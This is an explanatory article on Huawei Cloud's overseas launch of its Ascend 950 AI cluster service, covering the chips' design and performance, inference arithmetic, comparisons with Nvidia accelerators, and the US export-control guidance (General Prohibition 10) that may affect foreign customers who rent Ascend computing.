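# Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 AI computing service outside China

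## What Huawei Cloud began selling abroad, and the background to it

Huawei Cloud is the cloud-computing business of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips. On 30 November 2026 it opened its AI Cluster Service (AICS) to customers outside China. The service lets them use computing clusters built on the Ascend 950, an AI chip that Huawei designed. Customers in China had had the same service since 30 September, as TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) noted. Zhou Yuefeng (Peter Zhou), the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, had given both dates at a conference in Shanghai in September, according to *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* (Gibson, 2026).

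### Renting, buying and paying by the token

The Ascend 950 is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for neural networks. Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs (neural processing units), and reports often measure clusters in "cards", the boards that hold the chips. Customers who buy accelerators outright have to house, power, cool and repair them, and bear the loss in value when a better chip comes out. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps notes on AI hardware, puts the price of Huawei's 384-chip machine from 2025 at $8.2 million.

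A customer who rents leaves all of that to the cloud company. The chips stay in the provider's data centre, and the customer connects over a network, loads its own model, data and programs, and pays for capacity or time. A laboratory that needs a thousand accelerators for a six-week job can stop renting them when the job ends. TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* reported that Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud's larger rival in China, began renting out one of its big AI machines in August 2026, though only to domestic users.

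Huawei Cloud also sells access to finished models, under the name Agentic MaaS (model as a service). Customers of this kind of service send a question and get an answer without needing to know which chips ran the model, and they usually pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. According to the description Gibson reports, developers can call models from several suppliers with one click and no deployment. An AICS customer gets the machine and has to make a model run well on it. That is a bigger commitment, because most AI software was developed on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

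### Huawei Cloud as a company

Huawei Cloud ranks second in China by market share, behind Alibaba Cloud, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei Cloud Review and Global Sales Partner Policies for 2026*, which cites no survey for the ranking. Like other large cloud companies, it sells virtual servers, storage, databases, networking and security, along with AI development tools. It works with more than 40 distributors and 50 leading resellers abroad. The same article reports that sales through partners, in China and abroad combined, grew by more than 50% in 2025, and that Huawei Cloud and its partners serve hundreds of thousands of paying customers.

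On its website, Huawei Cloud claims a presence in more than 170 countries and regions, with 34 cloud regions and 101 availability zones. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one part of the world. An availability zone is a site within it that has its own power and network, so that a failure at one site leaves the others running. These totals include China, and a given cloud region may not have any Ascend 950s. But they show that Huawei Cloud had data centres, resellers and customers abroad well before November 2026, and so had an existing network through which to sell the new service.

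### What the chips do

AI accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To train a language model, a program shows it a sentence with the next word hidden, compares its guess with the real word, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. For example, a bank might train a model further on its own records, then use inference to answer a customer's question about a mortgage through its chatbot.

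Language models process text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Inference has two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, such as a 10,000-token contract followed by a question. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it.

A rough calculation shows that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, so it takes up 100 gigabytes of memory. Processing one token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion operations in all. Suppose also that the accelerator performs 1 PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) and can read 2 terabytes per second from its memory. Prefill of the 10,000-token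 contract then needs about two seconds of arithmetic but only 0.05 seconds to read the parameters once, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decode, each token needs only 0.0002 seconds of arithmetic, but the chip must still read all 100 gigabytes, which takes 0.05 seconds. It therefore generates about 20 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Cloud companies reduce this idle time by serving many users in the same pass, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each of them.

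This is why memory matters as much as raw speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the accelerator and joined to it by a very wide connection. In the example, doubling the memory's speed would double the speed of the answer, while doubling the arithmetic speed would change almost nothing. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), who holds the post in turn with other executives, explains that prefill needs a great deal of computing and less memory bandwidth, while decode and training need fast memory and fast links between chips. Huawei therefore makes the Ascend 950 in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

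Another way to speed things up is to use shorter numbers. FP8 and FP4 are formats that store a number in 8 and 4 bits. Eight bits allow at most 256 different values and four bits at most 16, so numbers lose precision. In the usual layouts, 2.3 becomes 2.25 in FP8 and 2 in FP4. Many models tolerate this surprisingly well, especially in inference. Shorter numbers also make the model smaller (the 100 gigabytes above become 50) and let the chip do more operations per second. Because speed depends on the format, a speed figure for an AI chip means little unless the format is given. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that, according to Huawei, a cluster of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards reaches 1 EFLOPS (a million trillion operations per second) in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4.

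Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters in FP8 takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so ten accelerators with 100 gigabytes each would have to share it and pass intermediate results to one another for every token. The chips spend much of their time waiting if they are connected by ordinary network cables. A supernode is a group of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat the group as one machine. Huawei calls its version a SuperPoD, which Xu defined as a single logical machine made up of several physical ones. The $8.2 million machine, which has up to 384 chips, is an example. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major Chinese computing vendor at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 showed a supernode.

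### From the first Ascend chips to the 910C

Huawei (2018) announced the Ascend series in Shanghai in October 2018, along with CANN, the software layer through which programs use the chips, and cloud services that run on them. Huawei therefore planned to rent out Ascend computing from the beginning. Of the two chips announced, the Ascend 910 was for data centres and the Ascend 310 was for small devices such as smartphones and smartwatches, according to Futuriom's *Huawei Launches Ascend Chip, AI Strategy* (2018). The 310 came out in 2018 and the 910 in August 2019.

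Huawei (2019) presented the 910 as the most powerful AI processor in the world, with 256 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. That claim did not hold for long, but the chip's design was not the main thing that held Ascend back in the following years. The analysis firm TechInsights put the 910's peak performance within 20% of that of Nvidia's A100, and its score at about 90% of the A100's when clusters of 512 chips trained a standard image-recognition network. Huawei ran its tests with its own software, MindSpore.

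Between the announcement and the launch, the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other bodies to which nobody may send certain goods, software or technology without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, keeps the list. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including its chip-design company HiSilicon, with effect from 16 May 2019. BIS cited a US indictment accusing Huawei of evading US sanctions on Iran. The licence requirement covered every item subject to US export rules, and BIS would review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them by default. BIS added another 46 affiliates that August.

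HiSilicon designed chips but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them and on two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, for design software. At the launch of the 910, Eric Xu told journalists that the two software companies could no longer work with Huawei and that alternatives would always exist (Barrett, 2019, *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*). Xu also expected the listing to last. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded less calm when he wrote to staff that week of a "live or die moment".

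US restrictions hit Huawei harder in 2020. The original listing had left room for foreign factories to keep supplying Huawei, even when they depended on American tools. BIS restricted this supply in May and then tightened the rule again, as the legal analysis *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions Aims to Close Loopholes* explains. The new version required a licence for certain foreign-made products of US technology or software whenever Huawei had a part in the transaction. Leading chip factories all use American design software or production equipment, so the rule applied to them wherever they were. Huawei lost its supply of Ascend chips and could no longer sell systems that contained them, according to TechInsights, but customers could still rent the 910 through Huawei Cloud, which could keep selling the use of chips it already had.

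Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. According to Lockwood, TSMC made the first 910 on a 7-nanometre-class process, and SMIC makes the computing parts of the later 910C on its own second-generation process of the same class. (The figure labels a manufacturing generation; smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same area and less power for the same work.) So the chip Huawei was selling in volume in 2025 belonged to the same broad manufacturing class as its 2019 chip, while Nvidia's suppliers had moved to newer processes. Xu openly acknowledged that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei compensated for the weaker individual chips by connecting more of them together.

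The 910C was Huawei's main AI product of 2025. In March of that year, Huawei launched the 384-chip Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, with a claimed 300 PFLOPS. Xu said that by September Huawei had deployed more than 300 of them for over 20 customers, or about 115,000 chips if every machine was full. Huawei Cloud rented out computing on the same hardware under the name CloudMatrix384, the direct predecessor of the Ascend 950 service. Demand had jumped in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Huawei's engineers spent the following months getting the 910B and 910C to run it fast enough.

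Those older chips still do much of the computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia runs on 910B and 910C chips owned by Huawei and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group, based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures.

### Selling to Huawei and buying from it

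The US Entity List restricts what others may send to Huawei, but it does not forbid all business with the company. According to BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), people may pay Huawei for goods and import Huawei phones into the United States, but they need a licence to send a phone back to Huawei for repair, because that would be an export to a listed company. National Law Review's *US Adds Huawei and Affiliates to Department of Commerce Entity List* explains that the list is milder in this respect than the US Treasury's main sanctions list, which blocks all dealings with those on it.

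The listing alone therefore does not bar a company in Brazil or Malaysia from paying Huawei Cloud to rent Ascend computing. It could still matter if the customer supplied Huawei with American equipment or software. BIS's general guidance, *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), treats any transaction with a listed company as a "Red Flag", a sign that the other party should look harder before going ahead. In separate advice, BIS states that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that person", but that buyers of items subject to US export rules should check that the listed company obtained them with proper authorisation. Chips that a foreign factory makes with American tools can be subject to those rules, and in May 2025 BIS issued a warning about the Ascend chips themselves.

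## May 2025: the United States warns against using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies in every country that they could break US law by using Huawei's Ascend chips. Earlier US measures had largely left Huawei's customers alone. BIS explained its position in the three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). In the same round of announcements it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Peter Lichtenbaum, a trade lawyer and former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that the aim is to deter companies from using Chinese accelerators in place of American ones.

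### Why BIS presumes a violation

BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples of a much wider category. The category includes every chip that meets the technical limits of entry 3A090 on the US control list, which covers powerful AI accelerators, if the company that designed or made it is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or has a parent company there. Boards and servers that contain such chips can fall under the same prohibition.

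BIS considers it likely that all advanced Chinese accelerators depend on American software, technology or equipment, and so fall under US export rules through the foreign direct product rules. For a chip covered by these rules, the designer needs a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needs one to send the finished chips back. The 2020 rule on transactions involving Huawei can also require a licence. BIS inferred that, unless it had granted these licences, somebody had probably broken the rules before the chip reached a customer. It did not accuse Huawei of any particular illegal shipment.

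A company can in principle rebut this presumption by confirming that two authorisations existed, one for transferring the production technology to the factory and one for transferring the chips back. BIS told anyone planning to deal with such a chip to ask the supplier about these first. But BIS announced in 2019 that it would refuse licences for Huawei by default, so a Huawei Cloud customer is unlikely to get that confirmation.

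### How General Prohibition 10 works

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) extends liability beyond the company that broke the export rules to anyone who knowingly deals with the goods afterwards. It resembles laws on stolen property, under which someone who buys a bicycle from a stranger at a tenth of its value, strongly suspecting it was stolen, can commit an offence even though someone else stole it.

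Nobody may sell, transfer, export, finance, order, buy, store, use, lend, transport or "otherwise service" the item, in whole or in part, and the rule forbids several other acts as well. A related provision, Lichtenbaum notes, also forbids negotiations to bring such acts about, so a company could be at risk before it has signed anything.

GP10 applies only to those who know of a violation, but under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told the public that Ascend chips were probably the product of a violation. The guidance added no new prohibition, but a company that later uses one of the chips will find it hard to plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has effectively ensured that the knowledge requirement is met, and that a company that cannot show BIS authorisation for the chip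 may be liable.

BIS had used this method once before. For years it applied GP10 mainly to companies that reported their own illegal exports and then had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent breach of US controls. From then on, a mechanic in any country who serviced one of those planes was on notice. BIS had identified the planes individually, from their flights, but with the Ascend chips it went further and presumed a violation behind every chip in a category.

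The penalties can include imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. A company that loses its export privileges can no longer take part in trade in items covered by US export rules, including Nvidia's accelerators. This is probably the most serious threat to a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States.

BIS made one exception: it will not act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out its technical capabilities, for instance by testing it to destruction. The exception concerns individual chips, so a company that rented a whole cluster for a month's trial could not safely rely on it.

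### "Anywhere in the world"

In its first press statement, which was blunter than the guidance, the Commerce Department said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The department soon replaced this with a statement about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, The Japan Times reported.

The change was smaller than it looked. The new statement described a violation as a risk rather than a certainty, which fits the guidance better because BIS's argument rests on probability. But BIS still addressed the guidance itself to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". On 19 May, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that Washington had revised the language but left the substance of the restrictions unchanged, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

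The dispute came just after US and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs to 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American goods. China first objected to the warning on 15 May, while still lifting retaliatory measures as it had promised, according to *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. On 19 May, China accused Washington of undermining the Geneva consensus.

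Two days later the ministry turned to threats. A spokesperson said in a statement that any organisation or individual that implemented the US measures, or helped to enforce them, risked violating Chinese law, including the anti-foreign sanctions law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). That law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*).

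A company with business in both countries could now face legal risk whether or not it used Ascend chips. For example, a Singaporean bank with a branch in Shanghai may violate GP10 if it rents Ascend computing. If it cancels a contract with Huawei and cites the BIS guidance, the Chinese ministry may regard it as having implemented a US measure. Citing price or software instead would be much safer, so a company with legal worries has good reason not to disclose them. This makes it hard to tell from public statements how many customers the warning deterred.

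### The Malaysian announcement

On 19 May 2025, within a week of the US warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would be the first to activate Ascend-powered AI servers "at national scale". Teo's prepared remarks, which Bloomberg reviewed, mentioned 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Developing Telecoms reported Teo as saying that the initial cloud had eight Ascend chips and hosted a DeepSeek model, and that the Malaysian company Skyvast would run it.

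David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech the next day and cited them as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Lim (2025) in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*. The rule would have limited much of the world's access to American AI chips, and Malaysia's plan suggested that countries might turn to Huawei instead. Soon afterwards, Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation.

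Malaysia's trade ministry then described the project as a private initiative, separate from any national technology programme or agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policies, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

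Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. This is hard to reconcile with Teo's eight chips, unless they came through another seller or Huawei kept ownership of them. The timing suggests that Malaysia feared trouble with Washington, but Teo's office gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell how much the BIS guidance mattered.

### Does a remote customer "use" the chip?

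Skyvast's customers would have used the chips over a network, as AICS customers do. BIS did not mention cloud computing in the guidance, so a company that wants to rent an Ascend cluster has to work out from GP10's general wording whether it applies to them.

The ordinary meaning of "use" favours a strict reading. An AICS customer loads its own model onto the accelerators and directs a training run on them for weeks. Most people would call that using them, just as someone who hires a car uses the car. The guidance also lists "order" and "finance", which could apply if a court disagreed. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidance as warning against both direct and indirect involvement in transactions with these chips.

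BIS officials have also taken a broad view. After May 2025, they told industry groups that they would treat most activities connected to such a chip as raising a GP10 issue, Lichtenbaum reports. For example, they would regard a company that provides a software update for computers with Chinese accelerators as servicing the chips if the software supports their use. A customer that installs its own programs on a rented Ascend cluster is at least as closely involved with the chips.

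An AICS customer could first cite older BIS opinions in its defense. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, the customer buys a service from Huawei Cloud and never takes possession of the chips.

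Lichtenbaum's criticism of the officials' broad reading supports the same conclusion. If a company sells a part to someone who builds it into a server alongside a Chinese accelerator, the seller is arguably neither using nor servicing the accelerator. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for BIS's position unclear and urges the agency to explain its reasoning in an official document.

Neither argument helps an AICS customer much. In its older opinions, BIS considered whether cloud providers export anything when they sell computing capacity, but GP10 forbids using an item linked to an export-control violation, whether or not the user exports anything. An AICS customer also runs programs on the accelerator, unlike the seller in Lichtenbaum's example, who never uses it. The stronger reading therefore seems to be that renting a cluster counts as use, though BIS could have removed the doubt with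 one sentence about cloud customers.

Violating GP10 requires knowledge. People who pay for a model's answers by the token may not know which chips produced those answers, so they are less exposed than AICS customers, who have knowingly chosen an Ascend cluster.

A company that rents from Huawei Cloud may also face questions from its American suppliers, even those whose products have nothing to do with Huawei. Lichtenbaum advises companies to consider checking whether their customers' operations include Chinese accelerators, and to ask those customers to confirm that they comply with US rules.

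### Does it matter where the chips stand?

The location of the data centre makes little difference to the presumption, because BIS considers the violation likely to have occurred when the chip was designed and produced, before Huawei installed it. A Kenyan company that rents a cluster in China is in much the same position as one that rents a cluster in Nairobi.

The chips' location affects how many other parties could be liable. If Huawei moves chips abroad, a freight company transports them, a local data-centre owner may store them and a bank may finance the building. GP10 covers all three acts. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* includes foreign data centres among the businesses that BIS's May 2025 guidance concerns. Huawei Cloud can avoid involving most of these partners by serving foreign customers from data centres in China,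 but network delays would be longer and customers would have to send their data there.

### Does the guidance reach the Ascend 950?

Huawei announced the Ascend 950 four months after BIS published its list, so the list does not include it. The chip still belongs to the wider category if it exceeds the limits in entry 3A090, and readers can check this using Huawei's own figures.

US export rules score a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Since October 2023, the entry's main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800. Huawei's figure of 1 EFLOPS in FP8 for 1,024 cards equals about 977 trillion operations per second per card, which gives a TPP of about 7,800 when multiplied by 8 bits. The FP4 figure gives the same score because each card does twice as many operations with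 half as many bits. By Huawei's figures, the Ascend 950 is well over the threshold, and BIS considers all such chips from Chinese designers likely to be subject to US rules.

BIS promised to update the list as needed and never added the Ascend 950. That would be a weak basis for a company to argue that nobody was on notice about this chip, because BIS also stated that GP10 can apply to chips that are not on the list.

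A better defence would be that the Ascend 950 was designed and produced without American software, technology or equipment. BIS's presumption depends on their use at some stage. If Huawei and its manufacturers had replaced all of them by the time they made the chip, the foreign direct product rules would not cover it, and GP10 would not apply. But a customer could not prove this alone. Huawei would have to provide the evidence, which would show the US government how its supply chain works.

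### The position in December 2026

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn or amended the guidance, which still lists only the three 910 models. There also appears to be no public case of BIS punishing anyone for using an Ascend chip. The warning may well have deterred customers, but it has not yet led to a decision that clarifies how the law applies to cloud customers.

BIS's later measures mainly concern Chinese companies' access to American chips. According to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, BIS restated in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips, which lawyers regarded as more of a clarification than a new restriction. A more important rule took effect on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Huawei Cloud opened AICS to foreign customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*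 (BIS, 2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, until January 2027.

The new rule does not forbid a Brazilian or Kenyan company to rent Chinese chips, but both sides of the argument about "use" can cite it. BIS has now brought some remote computing under export controls, and Wiley's lawyers think this materially narrows its old position on the cloud without entirely overturning it. A Huawei Cloud customer could answer that, when BIS wanted to control remote access, it wrote an explicit rule with an explicit threshold, a combined TPP of 12 million (about 1,500 Ascend 950s). BIS also placed the duty to get a licence on those who supply chips to data centres or operate them, not on the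 people who log in.

The rule could affect Huawei more directly in five countries. Citing concern about diversion, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS also kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule on which its Ascend guidance relies. If BIS is right that Ascend chips fall under that rule, Huawei would need an American licence to ship them to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo, and shipping without one would be a new violation. Most local companies in the five countries now also depend on BIS licences for Nvidia's accelerators, which gives them another reason to be careful about renting Huawei's.

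## September 2025 to 2026: the Ascend 950 chips

On 18 September 2025, four months after the BIS warning, Xu told Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai which AI chips the company would release over the next three years. The first two were the Ascend 950PR, due in the first quarter of 2026, and the Ascend 950DT, due in the fourth. Both contain the same processor, but Huawei packages it with different memory in each. Huawei released the 950PR on schedule and the 950DT early. However, the chips in its current products are slower than Xu described, and the 950DT has a third less memory than he announced.

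### What Huawei planned and what it shipped

The 950PR reached the market in March 2026 on the Atlas 350, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. In June, Chen Lin, who runs Huawei Cloud's business in China, said Huawei would put the 950DT on its cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Huawei announced that supernodes with Ascend 950 chips had entered commercial use by 17 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

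*华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of that announcement, adds that Huawei had already deployed more than 1,000 of the new machines. This is probably a mix-up. TechNode gives the same figure for supernodes with the older 910C, and a thousand 950 machines of 1,024 chips each would need about three times as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The table compares the plan with three products, per chip. All the figures are Huawei's, and the interconnect figures count traffic in both directions.

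| | 950PR, plan | 950PR, Atlas 350 card | 950DT, plan | 950DT, Atlas 950 supernode | 950DT, Atlas 650E server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | 2 | 1.56 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 112 | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interconnect (TB/s) | 2 | up to 0.42 | 2 | 1.68 | up to 1.68 |

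The planned figures come from Xu's speech and, for the 950PR's memory, from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The speeds of the shipped 950DT are machine totals divided by the number of chips. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives the totals for a 64-chip cabinet, and its *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives those for an eight-chip machine.

The speeds are lower because some of each chip's cores are switched off. The processor has 36 cores for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need, and Huawei offers the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of them on. It reaches 1.03 PFLOPS in FP8 with 36 cores, 0.92 with 32 and 0.80 with 28. The 950PR comes with 32 or 28. Chipmakers commonly switch off cores so that they can sell chips in which a few are faulty. Xu's round figure of 1 PFLOPS therefore describes a chip with all 36 cores on, which none of the three products contains.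 Together, 1,024 of the chips used in the Atlas 950 provide 0.94 EFLOPS in FP8, so Huawei rounded up when it gave 1 EFLOPS for a cluster of that size.

The 96 GB version probably has less memory because of limits on what Chinese factories can make. The 950DT has four stacks of HBM. Epoch AI reasons that chips with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s. A capacity of 96 GB at the full 4 TB/s suggests four shorter stacks, with eight layers each instead of twelve. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is more likely to be able to mass-produce the eight-layer stacks. Huawei still lists a 144 GB version.

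The 950 is the first Ascend chip to support FP8 and FP4 directly, and most of its advantage over the 910C depends on these formats. It is slower in 16-bit arithmetic, so a training program that needs 16-bit numbers throughout would run slower per chip on the 950. Huawei's 16-bit figure of 300 PFLOPS for a machine with 384 of the older chips works out to 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, compared with 0.49 for a 950DT in the Atlas 950. Huawei partly addresses this with its own format, HiF8, which Xu described as nearly as precise as 16 bits and about as efficient as FP8.

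Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time, which is efficient but awkward when the data are scattered in memory. The 950 also lets programmers run many small threads side by side, the method Nvidia's CUDA software is based on. It fetches data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, so it wastes less bandwidth when a program needs only a few numbers from each memory location.

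### Why one processor has two kinds of memory

Huawei justifies the two versions by the difference between prefill, which is limited by arithmetic, and decode, which is limited by memory. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media resemble prefill, and Xu argued that such work does not need the most expensive memory. The 950PR therefore uses HiBL 1.0, which Huawei describes as cheaper than the standard types of HBM, and the 950DT uses the faster HiZQ 2.0.

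Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can answer a single request. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes up 70 GB if it has 70 billion parameters in FP8. A 950DT can read all of that at most 57 times per second (4,000 GB/s divided by 70 GB), so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single request. The limit is 23 for a 950PR with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 20 for the Atlas 350 card.

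A speed of 23 tokens per second is fast enough for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but slow for an AI agent that writes 10,000 tokens of code before anyone looks at the result. Writing that much would take more than seven minutes on a 950PR and about three on a 950DT. Prefill would take the same time on both, because each is planned to reach 1 PFLOPS. A prompt of 8,000 tokens needs about 1.1 quadrillion operations, so either version would process it in a little over a second.

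With batching, the chip serves many users in the same pass. A 950DT takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters once, which is enough time at 1 PFLOPS to do the arithmetic for 125 tokens. In principle, 125 users could each get 57 tokens per second, or about 7,100 in total. A 950PR would reach the same total with around 310 users, at 23 tokens per second each. On this simple calculation, slower memory makes each user wait longer but does not reduce total output.

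The calculation leaves out the KV cache, the intermediate results that the chip stores for each conversation and reads again for every new token. If the cache takes up 160 kilobytes per token, a realistic size for a model like this, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 1.3 GB. A 950DT with 96 GB has room for 20 such conversations alongside the model. Each pass then reads about 96 GB and takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second and the chip produces about 840 in total.

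With the planned 144 GB, the same chip could hold 57 conversations and produce about 1,600 tokens per second. Its bandwidth would be no higher, but each reading of the parameters would serve nearly three times as many users. For this job, having 48 GB less memory reduces output by about half. A 950PR with 128 GB could hold 45 conversations, but each pass would take so long that the chip would produce only about 560 tokens per second. An operator with both versions can run prefill on the 950PR and then send the cache to a 950DT for decode.

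Epoch AI suggests that Huawei also made the split because it could not get enough HBM. When the 950PR went into production, CXMT was making very little HBM but a good deal of LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Epoch AI suspects that HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, despite Huawei's description of it. In a picture that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The chip's planned bandwidth also suggests a slower type of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 950PR was to have 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of the 910C, which has the same 128 GB of memory.

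Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone else, yet its RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. A shortage therefore doesn't make the 950PR a bad design. But Nvidia can also offer its customers much faster memory in any quantity they are likely to rent, while the 950PR was the only version of the 950 that Huawei could make in large numbers in early 2026.

### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

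When Huawei launched the Atlas 350, it claimed 2.87 times the performance of Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reported the claim alongside the card's FP4 speed, but the H20 doesn't support FP4 arithmetic. The ratio matches the two cards' 16-bit speeds, 425 and 148 trillion operations per second. The H20 is also easy to beat on arithmetic because Nvidia slowed it down to meet US export limits. Its memory is still fast, and at 4 TB/s the H20 could generate up to 57 tokens per second in the example above, compared with 20 for Huawei's card. The Atlas 350 draws 600 watts, about 1.5 times as much as the H20, according to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce.

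Nvidia's H200 is a fairer comparison. It combines the processor of the H100, which first shipped in 2022, with 141 GB of memory at 4.8 TB/s, and it reaches 1.98 PFLOPS in FP8. A 950DT in Huawei's supernode has 46% of the H200's FP8 speed, 68% of its memory and 83% of its memory bandwidth. It is therefore less than half as fast in prefill, but it comes close in decode for a single user, with a limit of 57 tokens per second against the H200's 69.

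Nvidia's newer chips are much further ahead. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, 7.6 times the speed of a 950DT in the Atlas 950, with twice the memory bandwidth. Rubin, due in the second half of 2026, has about 35 PFLOPS and 22 TB/s, roughly 20 times the speed and 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will until at least 2030. The speed and bandwidth figures are peaks, and Epoch AI expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of the chip's capacity.

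*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) mentions suggestions that Huawei has deliberately understated the power of its single chips to avoid restrictions. It adds that clusters of modest chips might attract customers without drawing regulators' attention. The second idea doesn't fit the US rules, because even with 28 cores, the Ascend 950 has a total processing performance of about 6,400, well above the BIS threshold.

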